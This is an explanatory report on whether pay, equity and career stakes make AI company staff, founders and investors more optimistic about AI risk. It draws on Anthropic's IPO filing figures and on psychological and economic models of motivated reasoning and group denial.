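# Financial and career incentives toward optimism among AI builders and investors

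## What the charge against AI optimists says

Most people who know the most capable general AI systems well either work for the few companies that build them, usually called frontier AI companies, or have money in those companies. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their researchers, founders and investors often speak in public about AI risk, which here means the chance that advanced AI does very serious harm, up to human extinction. Governments and journalists give their opinions weight because few outsiders have worked with the newest systems. But many of these speakers would lose money, and perhaps a career, if the world decided that the work was too dangerous to continue. They have a conflict of interest because their duty to judge the risk fairly competes with a personal interest in finding the work safe enough.

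Critics of the industry claim that AI builders and investors rate AI risk low partly because they gain when AI is seen as safe enough to continue. Financial records can show whether they gain, and surveys can show how they rate the risk. It is much harder to check whether the gain affects the rating, because that depends on what the same person, with the same knowledge but no stake, would have thought. "Low" here means lower than the rating that person would have given without a stake. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent fits the charge if she would otherwise have said 30, even if AI turns out to be harmless.

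### The incentives and the Sinclair line

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wrote in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) that people whose careers, reputations, funding and stock options depend on the unobstructed development of AI will find it very difficult to accept that their product may be unsafe or may need regulation. He added that researchers are reluctant to make even small admissions because they fear these will lead to extra safety work, then a slowdown, and eventually a moratorium or ban. The paper is an academic survey of why people doubt AI risk, and conflict of interest is the last reason it lists. Most of the others have nothing to do with money. Some doubters work in other fields, some have not read the literature, and some have met only weak versions of the arguments.

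The incentives come in several forms. Staff at young technology companies receive part of their pay as equity (shares or rights to shares), which becomes theirs only on a schedule called vesting. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that employees there must stay six months before their stock vests. Staff also lose their salaries if their jobs end, and their careers depend on the field as a whole, since a ban would make a specialist's skills in training large models much less valuable. Investors want a return, and the sums are very large. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* put the company's expected value above $1 trillion. Quartz reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap".

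However, a single engineer's opinion does not move a share price, so owning shares gives her little reason to hold any particular view about risk, though it may affect her view of the company's prospects. Her daily life depends much more on whether she can do the job with a clear conscience and keep her colleagues' respect. If money shapes her beliefs, it may do so mostly by keeping her in a workplace where optimism is comfortable.

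Yampolskiy backed his argument with the remark that a man will struggle to grasp a point "when his salary depends upon his not understanding it". It is usually, and correctly, credited to the American novelist Upton Sinclair. Quote Investigator's *Long history of a famous quotation* traced the words to the Oakland Tribune of 11 December 1934, which was printing instalments of Sinclair's book about his failed campaign for governor of California. Sinclair recalled that he used to say it to his audiences. WIST (2020), an online collection of quotations, places it in chapter 20 of the finished book, published in 1935. Ralph Keyes, who wrote a reference work on misquotation, had doubted that Sinclair ever made the remark, but in *Ambivalence About Google* (2009) he said he found it within seconds once he could search scanned books. Some writers credit the journalist H. L. Mencken, without support.

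Sinclair's line is a campaign remark that wasn't based on a study. Quote Investigator also printed a similar remark from 1893 by the Nebraska congressman William Jennings Bryan, who said that it is useless to argue with a man whose opinion rests on a financial interest, and that one can only outvote him. Researchers can test Sinclair's claim about what a paid man is able to understand, but even if he were right, it would not follow that people should stop listening to such a man, as Bryan advised.

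### Four kinds of optimism

People use the word "optimist" in this debate for at least four opinions, which one person need not hold together:

- optimism about what AI can do and earn;
- optimism about the size of the risk, meaning the belief that grave harm is unlikely;
- optimism about management, meaning the belief that people will find adequate safeguards in time;
- optimism about one's own company, meaning the belief that it will handle the technology better than its rivals.

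Risk optimism is optimism about how large AI's risks are and how well they can be managed. It does not include optimism about AI's capabilities. An investor who expects AI to transform the economy may be very frightened of it, and a critic may dismiss the danger because they think chatbots are overrated.

Financial incentives may not affect all four opinions equally. Anyone selling AI wants buyers to believe that it is capable, and a dire warning can even help with that. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) rejects this theory, but describes the cynics' argument that if AI is clever enough to kill everyone, it must be clever enough for office work. Optimism about one's own company lets a worried person stay there, since she can think the danger is grave and still believe that the world is safer with her company in the lead. A survey that asks only about the chance of extinction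 would not measure this belief, which may be the one that financial incentives do most to preserve.

Anthropic's leaders are an example of this combination. On 26 October 2026 the company filed an S-1, which American law requires before a company sells shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company told investors its own technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, the founders said in the same document that they set up the company in large part to help the world avoid AI's dangers, and they presented the share sale as a step towards reducing them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* interpreted the filing as suggesting that Anthropic was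 best placed to deal with the risk. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* noted the company's warning that the wider industry might not adopt similar safety measures.

The company was more guarded about whether people can manage the danger in time, and told investors that it could not guarantee its safeguards. Amodei had sounded more hopeful in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, though he wrote there that it was "deeply unclear" whether human institutions were mature enough for the power that AI would bring. *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a hostile commentary, mockingly summed up his strategy as trust in humanity's record of pulling through at the last minute. The summary still describes a recognisable position, which is that the danger is high but things will probably turn out well, and that one's own company will help.

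### Four explanations of one remark

Suppose a researcher at a frontier AI company says, "We will learn to control these systems before they become dangerous." The remark could have at least four explanations, and each would leave different evidence.

An AI optimist's belief may be an induced belief, one that she came to hold after taking the job because of her pay, role or career. The likely mechanism is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) describes how this could happen to honest auditors, the accountants who check a company's books and whom that company hires and pays. Drawing on earlier psychological studies, the paper argues that people with a stake look for evidence that favours the answer they want and examine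 contrary evidence more harshly. Their judgment can also shift gradually. An auditor lets a borderline practice pass one year, has to justify that decision the next year, and after four years is helping the client to hide the past. The paper offers this sequence as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

If a financial or career stake makes someone more optimistic about AI, her confidential estimate of the risk should fall after she takes the job, and the estimates of colleagues with larger stakes should fall further. But learning can produce the same fall, because a new employee may see safety work that outsiders never hear about. Telling the two causes apart requires comparing her with people who saw the same evidence without acquiring the stake.

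Self-selection can make a workforce optimistic without anyone changing their mind, because optimists join and worried people stay away or leave. In that case, on the day of the job offer, the estimates of people who accept already differ from those of people who refuse, and they don't change afterwards. A dated record of someone's views can help show that the views came before the incentive. Alexander used one to answer the claim that AI companies invented their warnings for profit, pointing out that Amodei had debated the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. An optimist who held his views before he held shares can defend himself in the same way. But even if a stake did not create a belief, it may still keep the owner from giving it up when new evidence arrives.

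A strategic statement is a public claim that speakers make because it benefits them, though they don't privately believe it. It can be detected when they say something different in confidence or when paid only for accuracy, or when they sell their own shares while praising the company's future. *Gambling with our lives* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that after Coxon's public warning, one Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and another wrote that Coxon had taken the group chat public. These messages suggest that some staff were more pessimistic among themselves than in public, but they come from unnamed people, and nobody knows how many colleagues agreed.

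Corporate documents are harder to read this way. Nearly a third of Anthropic's filing consists of risk factors, but the finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that companies preparing to sell shares commonly publish long lists of risks, so a grim list proves little about anyone's private fears. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger to sound as normal as possible to investors.

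The last possibility is that the researcher believes what she says because the evidence supports it. In that case, equally informed people with nothing to gain should reach the same view, and her predictions should come true as often as she claims. Alexander applied the first check to the companies' warnings by citing a survey of mostly academic AI researchers, over half of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. The check is a good one but hard to apply, because so few people outside the companies know as much as those inside.

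These explanations can all be true of the same workforce. In an invented example, people qualified for a job put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent on average, while those who accept the job put it at 12 per cent. After three years, the same group puts it at 8 per cent privately and 3 per cent publicly. An outsider comparing the company's public position with expert opinion would see a 17-point gap, of which self-selection accounts for 8 points, changes of view after joining for 4, and strategic statements for 5. Some of the change after joining may reflect learning. The arithmetic also doesn't show which estimate is closest to the truth.

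### Motive, truth and testimony

Showing that someone has a motive to believe something does not show that it is false. Whether an AI system escapes control depends on the system and the people guarding it at the time, not on whether an optimist owns shares. When a researcher with a stake in AI publishes an argument or experiment, others can judge it on its merits, regardless of who paid her. Moore and colleagues also acknowledged the case for listening to interested parties, who often have the most relevant expertise. If the public refused to hear anyone with a stake in AI, it would hear very little from people who have used the newest systems.

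Motive matters when the public has to take someone's word. Moore and colleagues cited figures on American stock analysts, whose banks wanted business from the companies the analysts rated. In 2000 the NASDAQ share index fell 41 per cent, yet 99 per cent of analysts' recommendations were still "strong buy", "buy" or "hold". Although some of those shares may have been worth buying, clients learned almost nothing from the advice, because the analysts would probably have given it either way.

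For example, suppose a listener thinks a system is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. An independent expert would call it safe 90 per cent of the time if it were safe and 20 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, so her saying "safe" should raise the listener's confidence that it is safe from 50 to about 82 per cent. An expert with a large shareholding might call it safe 95 per cent of the time if it were safe and 80 per cent of the time if it were dangerous, so his saying "safe" should raise that confidence only to about 54 per cent. But if he says "dangerous", the listener should become 80 per cent confident that it is, because he would rarely say that about a safe system.

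Coxon relied on this logic when he told Mills that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested and no longer had anything to gain from the company's valuation. He kept his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* recounted how a Stanford political scientist asked him whether they undermined his credibility. The answer depends on how warnings affect the value of AI companies. If warnings lower it, the shares make his testimony more credible because he is speaking against his financial interest, but if warnings work as advertising, the shares make it less credible.

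Denying bias does little to refute the charge. In 2000 a representative of American accountants told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, that members of his profession would never let their own finances influence them. Moore and colleagues called such sentiments noble but weak as evidence, because a person with an unconscious bias would sincerely say the same. Such a person wouldn't write an incriminating memo either. But if neither an honest denial nor a lack of documents counts against the charge, it may be impossible to disprove. Accusers therefore need to specify what would count against it, such as a private estimate that doesn't change when the person acquires a financial stake.

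Critics make the same charge against people who earn their living by warning of AI risk, since donors might stop funding an institute that announced the danger was small. Anyone who tests the optimists for bias should therefore test these people too, and judge the results by the same standard.

This report starts with the size of the stakes, because the charge loses most of its force if they are small. It then covers formal models of how pay could shape belief, laboratory experiments in which researchers randomly assign the stake, and records of what people did with their own money. Next it turns to archives, first from tobacco companies and then from the Space Shuttle, leaded petrol and oil, where historians can compare what people knew privately with what they said publicly. After comparing research by funder, it examines what AI builders and investors say about risk, and the accounts of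 people who joined, stayed or left. It then discusses governments whose economies depend on AI investment, followed by arrangements that separate judgments of risk from money.

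## How much money rides on AI for staff, founders and investors

Private companies need not disclose how much of their stock employees own, so for years outsiders could only guess how much AI researchers stood to lose from a halt in AI development. The prospectus in Anthropic's October filing, written for buyers of its shares, is now the best evidence of the size of these stakes. It does not show how the holdings are divided among ordinary employees, so the press has relied on conflicting estimates.

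Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. The banks handling the sale took up an option on 147 million extra shares, bringing the total to 1.127 billion shares, worth about $94 billion at that price (Anthropic, 2026). According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed the first day at $97.17. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gave a price of around $88 on 23 November.

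### What Anthropic's staff hold

Staff hold most of their wealth as rights to shares. A stock option lets its owner buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, however much the share is worth later. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give an employee a free share once they have worked for long enough.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024. *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires*, a Reuters report on the prospectus published in The Business Times, put option holders' paper gains on that date at $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The exercise price averaged $2.91 a share overall, 52 cents for options from 2023 and earlier, and $1.30 for those granted in 2024. The finance chief, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024, and his gain on them at $83 a share is more than $1.1 billion.

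The $119 billion corresponds to a share price of about $70, close to the board's valuation in September. At $83 a share, the gain on the same options is about $142 billion.

Most newspapers printed a larger figure, about $232 billion. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* calculated it by adding 1.77 billion options to 1.03 billion stock units and multiplying by $83. Dividing by 5,300 employees gives about $44 million each. But staff could not collect all of that, because exercising the options would cost about $5 billion and some of the options may belong to people who have left. None of the stock units had met their service condition by the day of the listing, and about two-fifths of the option gains hadn't vested by the end of September. By this reckoning, staff had earned the right to keep a little less than 40 per cent of the $232 billion. The total also omits any shares that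 staff already owned outright.

Fore's headline figure of $430 billion for staff's overnight gains includes the seven founders' holdings and uses the first day's closing price of $97.17. At that price, the staff's options and stock units were worth about $272 billion and the founders' holdings about $163 billion, which together is close to Fore's total of $433 billion. Investors had already paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share in May, so the wealth did not all appear overnight. After the price slipped to $88, Fore put the total at nearer $350 billion, but the same calculation gives about $394 billion.

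The value of staff stakes varies widely around the average because the share price rose so fast that the date of joining mattered more than rank. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated the spread assuming a company value of $2 trillion. The economics blog Noahpinion reprinted his figures. That value corresponds to about $118 a share, so the last column of the table multiplies his estimates by 0.7 to match the offer price.

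| Year hired | People | Estimate each, at $2 trillion | Same holding at $83 a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 or earlier | 300 to 500 | $110m to $400m | $77m to $280m |
| 2024 | 440 to 640 | $200m to $300m | $140m to $210m |
| 2025 | about 1,360 | $70m to $95m | $49m to $67m |
| 2026 | about 3,000 | $10m to $20m | $7m to $14m |

Over half the workforce is in the bottom row, so the typical employee holds far less than $44 million.

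According to Mint, Hill estimated that about 5,100 employees, or 96 per cent of the staff, held more than $1 million. Sacra, a research firm, put the number at roughly 2,800, including former employees. Hill's estimate covers the whole pool of options and stock units, including those that people have yet to earn, while Sacra counted only vested equity, before tax, at a lower company value of $1.35 trillion. The 3,000 people hired in 2026 had little time to vest anything, which probably accounts for most of the gap. Both firms used models, and Reuters could not verify either estimate.

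### Vesting, tender offers and the right to sell

At $83 a share, Anthropic employees' unvested stock awards come to about $140 billion, or $26 million per employee. Anyone who resigns normally loses them, so the average employee has a strong reason to stay for the next year or two, whatever she thinks of the company. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reported that Anthropic expected to book the remaining cost of its stock units over about 2.1 years on average, a rough guide to when they vest. Some of the units also depended on the listing going ahead, so their holders had a direct interest in avoiding delays.

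Vested shares in a private company are still hard to turn into cash. Anthropic warned in May 2026 that any sale its board had not approved was void, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026). Staff therefore had to wait for a tender offer, an arranged sale at a set price, and each one came with conditions. When Anthropic bought back shares in 2025, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20 per cent of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, The Decoder reported in *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

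The next offer was far bigger. In February, Gülen (2026) expected purchases of $5 billion to $6 billion (*Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*). When the sale closed in April, holders had sold about $4.66 billion at $25.91 a share, so some kept shares they could have sold.

Sellers in these offers missed most of the rise. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* traced the price from $5.61 in March 2025 to $14.10 that September, $25.91 in February 2026 and $71.43 in September 2026. An employee who sold the full $2 million in 2025 gave up shares later worth almost $30 million at the offer price. Colleagues who saw this had reason to keep their shares the next time, which leaves more of their wealth dependent on the company.

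Companies usually bar insiders from selling for three to six months after a listing, but Anthropic released its shares in stages. Staff who were not founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, and up to another 35 per cent after the company publishes its results for 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* quoted a market strategist who expected those results in January. An employee who sold as much as possible on 19 November therefore had to keep the other 90 per cent of her shares for about two months, and a serious accident or a new law restricting AI in that time would reduce what she received for them.

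Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explained that most staff will have to make later sales under a written plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The financial regulator requires at least 30 days between making the plan and selling, and Anthropic is extending the wait to 60 days for many employees. These rules make insider trading harder, since a researcher who sees an alarming test result cannot rush to sell before the public hears of it. But they also mean that she will probably still own the shares when the result comes out.

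### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI is not publicly traded, so the public knows less about what its staff own. Business Standard's *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI* (2025) put OpenAI's value at $500 billion in October 2025. Current and former staff sold investors about $6.6 billion of shares at that valuation in a tender offer that month, according to Reuters reporting at the time. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's stock pay in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million per employee.

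That average isn't comparable to Anthropic's $44 million, because it covers one year's awards at the value the company assigned them, while the $44 million is what several years of awards were worth after the share price had soared. Stock worth $1.5 million at Anthropic's March 2025 price would have been worth about $22 million at the offer price.

OpenAI's staff are still waiting for a listing. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had filed its listing papers confidentially, and Noahpinion put OpenAI's target value at $1.25 trillion. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the company had delayed its listing to address safety concerns, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. If so, OpenAI's leaders put off a very large financial gain for the sake of safety, which is evidence against the claim that money decides everything. But they may have had other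 reasons, as The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* described a difficult market for AI stocks that autumn. It also reported that OpenAI might list as early as 2027.

Pay at Google DeepMind and Meta depends less on frontier AI, because staff receive shares in much larger businesses that earn most of their money from advertising. Staff can also sell vested shares on the stock market. Alphabet, which owns Google, was worth about $3.5 trillion in November 2026. A setback confined to AI models would hurt its shares much less than Anthropic's, though Alphabet's price also reflects hopes for its own AI. Investors who worry about the cost of data centres might welcome a pause that cut Meta's spending.

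xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is now a division of his rocket company SpaceX, which listed in June 2026. Mint reported that the SpaceX listing created around 4,400 millionaires among some 22,000 staff, a much smaller share than at Anthropic. Their fortunes rest largely on rockets and satellites, so a pause in AI would probably cost them less. Musk himself could not sell for 366 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX*.

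### Founders and outside investors

Anthropic's seven founders each owned shares worth about $19.9 billion at the offer price, according to Forbes' estimates reported by Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that each intended to sell 3,378,378 shares in the offering. Together that makes 23,648,646, exactly the number existing owners sold, so the founders were apparently the only existing owners to sell. Each received about $280 million and kept more than 98 per cent of their shares. They must wait longer than their staff to sell more. From mid-2027 at the latest they may transfer up to 29 per cent of their shares, and the rest become free about a year after the listing.

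Anthropic's founders can keep control of the company while owning little of it. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A founder can part with up to 98 per cent of his or her ordinary shares and keep a say in those votes. The founders now hold the largest personal stakes in Anthropic as well as the most power over its decisions, but one who sold nearly all of his or her shares would keep that say and lose most of the financial motive for optimism.

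Amazon and Google own the largest outside stakes in Anthropic. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* gave their holdings after the listing as 14.7 and 13.7 per cent, and calculated that each dollar on the share price adds about $1.9 billion to Amazon's stake and $1.8 billion to Google's. At $83 a share, the stakes are worth roughly $158 billion and $149 billion. Neither company has a vote through these shares. Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) explained that Amazon bought in early by lending money it could exchange for shares at $2.09 or $5.05 each. Exchanging all of it would raise Amazon's stake to almost 24 per cent.

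These sums are large, but they matter less to Amazon than a smaller holding does to an Anthropic engineer. A 10 per cent fall in Anthropic's price would cost Amazon about $16 billion, less than 1 per cent of its $2.8 trillion value.

Chip makers and cloud companies have more at stake as Anthropic's suppliers than as its shareholders. Seven technology companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Microsoft and Google, agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares alongside the listing. Nvidia and Google are taking $10 billion each. Anthropic has committed to about $900 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing. Google, Microsoft, AMD and Broadcom are both shareholders and suppliers. A pause in training larger models would threaten those orders even if Anthropic's shares held their value.

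Venture funds, which invest in young companies, have made some of the largest gains relative to what they put in. Anthropic's prospectus does not list their stakes by name, but Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* collected press reports of them. Menlo Ventures had turned about $1 billion into $14 billion, Spark Capital had turned $777 million into $7 billion, and ICONIQ Capital had turned $6 billion into $17 billion. Partners in such funds usually keep around a fifth of the profit, so Menlo's gain could be worth more than $2 billion to a small group of people. Owning a stake does not determine an investor's view of the danger. Anthropic's investors also include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded research on AI risk for years.

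### What a pause would cost

If governments agreed to pause the training of more capable models and Anthropic's share price fell by 10 per cent, the average holder, with $44 million in shares, would lose about $4.4 million. Someone earning $190,000, the top salary for an administrative job Anthropic advertised in 2024, would need 23 years to earn that much before tax. An employee hired in 2026, with $7 million to $14 million in shares, would lose the equivalent of four to seven years of that salary. A founder would lose about $2 billion.

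Nobody knows whether 10 per cent is the right figure. The price fell 13 per cent from open to close on the first day of trading, with no pause in AI development. A long ban could lower the price much further, because buyers are paying for years of future growth. A short pause that left existing products on sale might do little harm, and would save some training costs.

People who lose $4.4 million of their $44 million are still very rich. Many would hardly change how they live, so the loss may matter less to them than you would expect from a sum equal to 23 years of salary. A loss would matter more to a recent recruit who has vested little and is counting on the money to buy a house.

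An employee also risks far less than $4.4 million by speaking out. If her public warning raised the chance of a 10 per cent fall by one in ten thousand, her expected loss would be about $440. For a founder whose warning raised it by the same amount, the expected loss would be about $200,000, and a founder's warning would probably raise it more. Most employees would lose much more by resigning, because they would give up unvested shares worth $26 million on average. If these sums influence behaviour, they should therefore discourage ordinary staff more from leaving than from admitting doubts, while founders have more reason than staff to be careful about what they say.

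### Careers and standing

A pause would also cost people the extra pay that their specialist skills earn. For example, a hypothetical 30-year-old engineer earns $400,000 a year in frontier AI and could earn $250,000 in other software work. Over 30 years the difference comes to $4.5 million, about as much as the average Anthropic holder would lose from a 10 per cent fall in the share price. She faces that loss even if she owns no shares.

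Experience at a leading company also helps people raise money for their own companies. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic, and OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, founded Safe Superintelligence, which Noahpinion lists at a value of $32 billion. Even staff who dislike their employer may therefore want the field to keep growing.

Status is harder to measure than money. Noahpinion's author, who bought Anthropic shares on the first day, wrote that almost every smart person he knew in Silicon Valley either worked at the company or had strongly considered it. He also described parties in the hilltop mansions of people he had shared potluck suppers with three years earlier. These are his impressions of his own circle, but they suggest how much status a job in AI now carries there. A researcher who came to think the work too dangerous would have to tell her friends that the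 work behind their success was a mistake.

Career stakes can also favour caution. A pause would probably raise demand for people who test AI systems for danger, and someone who resigns in protest may gain respect, invitations and a new profession. But while an employee can end her financial interest by selling her shares over a year or two, her training and reputation can give her a reason to want AI work to continue long afterwards.

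## Models of how pay could shape belief

Someone whose shares and career would lose value if AI development paused has a reason to want AI to be safe enough to continue. But wanting something to be true does not by itself make people believe it. Psychologists and economists have proposed several ways in which a financial or career stake could change beliefs. They have also shown how a workforce can become optimistic without money changing anyone's mind. These models lead to different predictions about who should be most optimistic, so evidence could in principle distinguish between them.

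### From wanting to believing

Ziva Kunda, a psychologist at Princeton, gave the standard account of how goals affect reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. A person can have both, as when a safety researcher wants to know whether a model is dangerous but would prefer that it isn't.

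In Kunda's account, a person with a directional goal searches her memory for facts and rules that would support the conclusion she wants. She then tries to build a justification that she thinks would persuade a neutral observer, and if she succeeds, she accepts the conclusion. She feels objective because she doesn't notice that her search left out other relevant memories. An AI engineer might recall the safety techniques that worked and the past technology scares that came to nothing, but with a different goal she might have recalled the failures just as easily.

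People also test unwelcome evidence harder. *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest* (Moore and Loewenstein, 2004) cites the psychologist Thomas Gilovich's observation that people ask "Can I believe it?" about a claim they like and "Must I believe it?" about a claim they dislike. Kunda gave students an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who drank a lot of it were less convinced than women who drank little, but men showed no such difference, and neither did women who read that the health risk was minor. In another experiment she reviewed, supporters and opponents of capital punishment read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side raised reasonable objections to the methods, such as that the sample was too small, but mainly against the study it disliked. The two sides ended further apart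 than they began.

Kunda concluded that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits". She described an experiment in which people watched a man get a perfect score on a history quiz. The experimenters had told some of them that he would be their partner in a later game and others that he would be their opponent. Future opponents rated him less able than future partners did and put more of his score down to luck, but they still rated him above average.

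Experts disagree about how to estimate the chance of an unprecedented AI catastrophe, so an engineer who would like a low estimate can find intelligent arguments for one. She would find it harder to reach the conclusion she prefers about an accident that she investigated herself. If motivated reasoning contributes to optimism about AI, optimists should therefore differ most from neutral experts on long-range forecasts and least on results that anyone can check.

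In many of the studies Kunda reviewed, people may instead have doubted the evidence because it conflicted with what they already knew. An engineer who has worked with AI for years without serious trouble has some reason to doubt an alarming paper, whether or not she owns shares. This objection does not apply to the quiz experiment, because the experimenters assigned partners and opponents at random. The same is true of experiments that assign a financial stake at random.

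Careful thought may not remove the bias, even on important questions. Kunda found that people who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer of some errors, provided they knew this before they saw the evidence. But she suspected that when people also want a particular answer, careful thought may help them build a better case for it. She offered this as an intuition that nobody had yet tested properly. Moore and Loewenstein added that self-interest affects judgment automatically, whereas remembering a professional duty takes deliberate effort, and busy people have less effort to spare. This would apply to staff hurrying to release a new model.

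### The price of a comfortable belief

In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) argue that people don't correct false beliefs because they enjoy expecting good things. An optimist feels better now but makes worse decisions later, when she acts on a wrong estimate. In the model, she holds the beliefs that maximize her average well-being over time, and these are usually somewhat too hopeful.

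Suppose that lowering a risk estimate by x percentage points brings x units of comfort and does x²/20 units of harm through worse decisions. These numbers are invented, but the harm from small errors does typically grow with the square of the error. Lowering the estimate by 1 point brings 1 unit of comfort and does a twentieth of a unit of harm. The best choice is to lower it by 10 points, which brings 10 units of comfort and does 5 units of harm. Beyond that, each extra point adds more harm than comfort. If errors did half as much harm, the best choice would be to lower it by 20 points.

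People should therefore be most biased where their mistakes harm them least. An engineer who wrongly believes that her code works finds out within the hour. If she wrongly believes that AI won't cause a catastrophe in ten years, she loses almost nothing, because her decisions hardly affect whether it happens. A founder's decisions matter more, but most of the harm from a founder's mistake would fall on other people, and in the model only harm to the believer limits the bias. Both would therefore be more realistic about next year's revenue, which affects their own wealth, than about extinction.

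Brunnermeier and Parker treated this process as unconscious, so people in their model don't choose to deceive themselves and can't work out the true odds by reflecting on their own motives. They also described an earlier model, by George Akerlof and William Dickens (1982), that comes closest to the charge against AI builders. In that model, workers choose a dangerous industry with a realistic view of the danger and later distort their beliefs to reduce their fear. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, the workers take the job for the higher wages, then persuade themselves that it is not hazardous and don't buy the available safety equipment.

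These workers' mistakes can injure them, which gives them some reason to see the danger clearly. An AI engineer, by contrast, would face an AI catastrophe whether or not she took the job, so a low estimate of the risk spares her guilt more than fear. Kunda's review suggests that people tend to revise an attitude to fit what they have done when they acted freely and could foresee the harm, but much less when they have another way to think well of themselves. An engineer who donates much of her income or works on safety may have such a way, and could then keep both the job and a high estimate of the risk.

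### Denial that spreads between colleagues

In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) examined when one person's denial makes denial more tempting for others. He modelled a team whose members share the results of a project and all receive the same news about it. After bad news, a member can accept it and stop working on the project, or ignore it, stay hopeful and carry on. Nobody has private information, so denial can't spread through members learning from each other.

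Denial spreads because colleagues affect each other's prospects. Suppose that continuing a project after bad news does harm, and that most of each member's income depends on the others' work. If a member's colleagues accept the news, they stop, and accepting it brings her only disappointment. If they ignore it, they go on doing damage, and accepting the news means accepting that they are about to ruin her. The truth is then more painful, so she is more tempted to ignore it, and her own persistence makes it more painful for them. Bénabou called this "Mutually Assured Delusion". The effect reverses when persistence helps the team even in bad times, as it often does in sport, because other people's optimism then makes bad news milder and easier to accept.

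Under one condition, a team can settle into either realism or denial:

(1 − q)(θH − θL) < (1 − α)(−θL)

Here q is the chance of good news, θH and θL are the project's expected value after good and bad news, and 1 − α is the share of each member's result that depends on the others. With an 80 per cent chance of good news and values of +10 and −10, the left side is 4 and the right side is 10 times 1 − α, so both outcomes are possible when more than 40 per cent of each member's result depends on the others. If the bad value is only −2, the left side is 2.4 and the right side can't exceed 2, so the condition fails however much the members depend on each other. Members must also value hope moderately, because people who value it little always face the facts and people who value it greatly never do. Within that range, two teams with similar people and the same evidence could reach opposite views.

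Bénabou thought denial was most likely in ventures with new and complex technology, a profitable upside and a small chance of disaster, especially if members cannot easily leave because they have specialist skills, a reputation or investments they can't sell. He was not writing about AI, but the description fits a frontier AI company whose staff are waiting for their shares to vest. Because the danger from AI also crosses company boundaries, an engineer who expects rival companies to carry on regardless has the same reason to ignore it as one whose own colleagues are in denial.

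Another of his results fits the AI industry less well. In the model, staff take their attitude to bad news from their leaders, because workers suffer badly from a manager's mistakes while a manager suffers little from one worker's. If attitudes spread this way, Anthropic's staff should be more worried than staff at companies whose leaders dismiss the danger, since Anthropic's leaders have warned publicly about catastrophe. Staff may instead learn from such leaders to be confident that their own company can manage the danger.

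Bénabou also explained why such a team would reject a dissenter. Once members have committed themselves, hearing the truth only spoils their hopes. But denial harms them even when the news is good, because someone who knows she would have ignored bad news can't fully trust her memories of good news. He argued that organisations therefore benefit from setting up protections for dissenters in advance, even though nobody will want to hear them later. He acknowledged that nobody had yet formally studied motivated beliefs across a whole company or market, and he relied on case studies and official inquiries as evidence.

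### Optimism without bias

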